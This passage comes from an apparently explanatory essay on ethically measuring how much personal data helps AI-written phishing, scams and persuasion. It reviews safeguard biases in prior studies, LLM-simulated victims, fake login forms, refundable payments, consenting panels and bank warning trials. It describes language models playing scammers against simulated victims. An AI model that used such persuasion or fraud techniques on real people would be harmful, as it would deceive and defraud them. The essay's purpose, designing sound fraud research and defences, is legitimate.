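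Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements. Participants weren't allowed to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the charities didn't exist. Afterwards, they watched a video about the deception and had to take a quiz to show they understood it. A company review committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

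That rule protected the deception but removed a defence that real targets have. Most safeguards in these studies probably biased the results in one direction or the other:

| Study | Safeguard | Probable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Warned staff about phishing a week earlier | Too few clicks, and possibly too large a gain from personal data |
| | Used small local models, partly for privacy | Weaker personalized emails, so too small a gain from personal data |
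| | Removed four inappropriate emails by hand | Practically none |
| | Explained the test to anyone who clicked | Slightly too few clicks, if people told colleagues |
| Gressel and colleagues | Asked for consent to a study with assigned partners | Too much compliance, because people trusted the study |
| | Excluded people in severe distress | Too little compliance, if distressed people are easier to exploit |
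| | Limited the chats to one platonic week of text | Too little compliance |
| | Monitored the chats and set rules for stopping | None, since nothing triggered the rules |
| | Asked people to install a harmless app | Too much compliance compared with a payment |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Invented the organizations and products | Too little compliance, because the model couldn't use a trusted name |
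| | Kept participants in the browser window | Too much compliance, because nobody could check |
| | Put only small bonuses at stake | Too much compliance |
| | Explained the deception afterwards | None in this study, but perhaps more suspicion in the next |

Nobody knows how large these biases are, so researchers cannot correct for them in the 46% who installed the app or the 62% who staked a bonus. A comparison between personalized and generic messages is more robust, because most safeguards affect both groups. If a warning halves both click rates, the ratio between them stays the same.

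But some safeguards affect the groups differently. In Braunschweig, the small models wrote only the personalized emails, while GPT-4o or a person wrote the generic ones. Confining people to a browser window could also inflate the gain from personal data. Someone who can't look up a caller has to judge by whether the details sound right, which is where personal data helps the caller most.

### Simulated victims

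Researchers can also have a language model simulate the victim, so no real person loses anything. They could then run thousands of fraud trials that would be unethical with human participants, but the results would be useful only if the simulated victims reacted as real people do.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested this in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, using persuasion about climate change and plastic waste. They recruited 1,200 Americans, simulated each of them from their traits, and added 1,200 simulated people with entirely invented profiles. Each participant, real or simulated, either read a fixed text or chatted for up to five rounds with a generic chatbot or one that first asked about their age, hobbies and views.

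The real people barely changed their answers, while the simulated people changed theirs a lot. The table shows average changes the researchers report for particular conditions, rescaled so that each scale's maximum is 100.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated copies | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intentions to help the environment | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
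| Attitudes to sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |

Basing the simulated people on real ones helped, but the simulations still overstated the changes by factors of roughly 3.5 to 16. That range is too wide for researchers to correct a simulation by dividing its results by a fixed number. The simulated people even changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they already used, which a short chat can't affect.

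Simulations may also be bad at choosing between methods. Before recruiting anyone, Doudkin and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated conversations to choose the most promising persuasion strategies, and they dropped one that relied on scientific information. But in the British political experiments, an instruction to use facts and evidence produced the largest shifts in real people's opinions, so the simulations may have led Doudkin's team to drop the best strategy.

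Among the real participants, the personalized chatbot did no better overall than the generic one. This fits the small gains in other opinion experiments, but the personalized chatbot also had less time to persuade because it spent its first two rounds collecting information.

Simulated people can also be too hard to fool. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns, and the scam succeeded in only about 4–5%. The victim's instructions described an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation, which hints at a scam, much like asking a person whether an email is phishing. About a fifth of the English conversations and more than a quarter of the Chinese ones broke down, usually within three turns and often apparently because of a model's safety rules.

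Depending on its instructions, a simulated person may be more compliant or more suspicious than a real one. Simulated victims also have no savings to lose, and Yuan and colleagues replaced all sums and passcodes with placeholders. Simulation can't yet show how many more people would comply, but it can help test parts of personalization that don't depend on the victim's reaction, such as whether a model gets facts about someone right and retains them after a week of messages.

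### Passwords and payments without the loss

Phishing tests on real people could safely measure more than clicks. A fake login page can record that someone typed a password and pressed the button without sending or storing the password. The researchers learn only that the person submitted something, so a data breach would expose very little.

With such a form, researchers can't tell a real password from nonsense typed by a suspicious person, so they would somewhat overstate compliance. They could still measure whether the gain from personal data grows or shrinks between the click and the password. If 3% of people submit a password after a generic email and 4.5% after a personalized one, an experiment needs about 2,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Braunschweig had 4,010 employees with public information, and splitting them evenly would have given about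 a 70% chance.

Payments are harder to measure ethically. Researchers could let people go through every step and stop the page just before any money moves, but then pressing the final button amounts to submitting another form. Or they could take the payment and refund it the same day. A real payment is a more accurate measure because it includes the bank's checks and the moment when the person sees the money leave the account. However, taking it without prior consent is still fraud, even if the money is refunded.

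A refundable payment is more realistic for some frauds than for others. A fake parcel message may ask for a redelivery fee of under £2, so researchers could ask for the same amount. The criminal is after the card details, but the victim doesn't know that. No ethics board would let researchers take someone's savings for a day, so for investment fraud a refundable payment could test only a small first deposit. That could show whether a model with a profile gets more people to start paying, but not whether they would go on to pay more.

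### People who agree to be tested later

Researchers could solve much of the consent problem by getting consent long before the test. They would recruit people who agree to receive harmless imitation frauds at unknown times over the next year and to let the researchers look them up online. Months later, the researchers would randomly assign each person to receive either a personalized or a generic message. It would arrive on an ordinary working day, when the person probably isn't thinking about the study.

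Yu and colleagues came close to this when they used a fake government agency to test members of a long-running study, but they did not ask the members about the test first.

Volunteers would probably be more alert than other people for a while, which would lower compliance. Their alertness could either raise or lower the gain from personal data. A coworker's correct name may reassure a wary person, or remind them that they gave someone permission to look them up. Researchers could check this by testing some volunteers a month after they enroll and others after a year. If compliance rose but the gain stayed the same, alertness probably wasn't distorting the comparison.

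Panel members who have been told to expect harmless frauds may also mistake a criminal's message for one of them and play along, a danger that ordinary phishing tests mostly avoid. The researchers would have to tell members to treat every suspicious message as real, never reward them for responding, and give them a number to call about any message that worried them.

If 10% of people click on a generic message, a panel of about 1,400 would have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% relative gain from personal data, to 15%. Detecting a 5% gain, to 10.5%, would take about 115,000 people. A realistic panel could show whether the large gain in phishing clicks persists when both groups get messages with the same topic and sender, but it couldn't detect a gain as small as the one in opinion experiments.

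### Warnings about real fraud

Banks can study real payments without staging a fraud or deceiving anyone, because criminals are already targeting their customers. When a customer is about to pay someone new, the bank can show one of several warnings at random and later compare how many payments turned out to be fraudulent after each warning. Beneficence requires that everyone gets a warning at least as good as the existing one, so the study should not include a group that gets none.

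Researchers can't assign criminals to use personal data, but they can test whether victims rely on such data. They could warn some customers that a caller who knows their name and recent payments may still be a criminal, and warn others, in a message of the same length and novelty, that a real bank never rushes them. If the warning about personal details prevented more fraud, that would suggest those details had been convincing many victims.

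The opposite result would be less informative. Customers may ignore a warning because they have seen too many, or because the criminal has told them what to expect and how to answer. The bank would also have to count abandoned legitimate payments, since a frightening enough message stops those too.

A bank that handled a tenth of the 248,070 authorised fraud cases UK Finance counted in 2025 would see about 2,000 a month. If most of those payments passed through a screen that could show the warning, the bank would need less than two months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between the two versions. It could also ask victims afterwards what the criminal had known about them, though many wouldn't know which facts the criminal already had and which they themselves revealed during the call.
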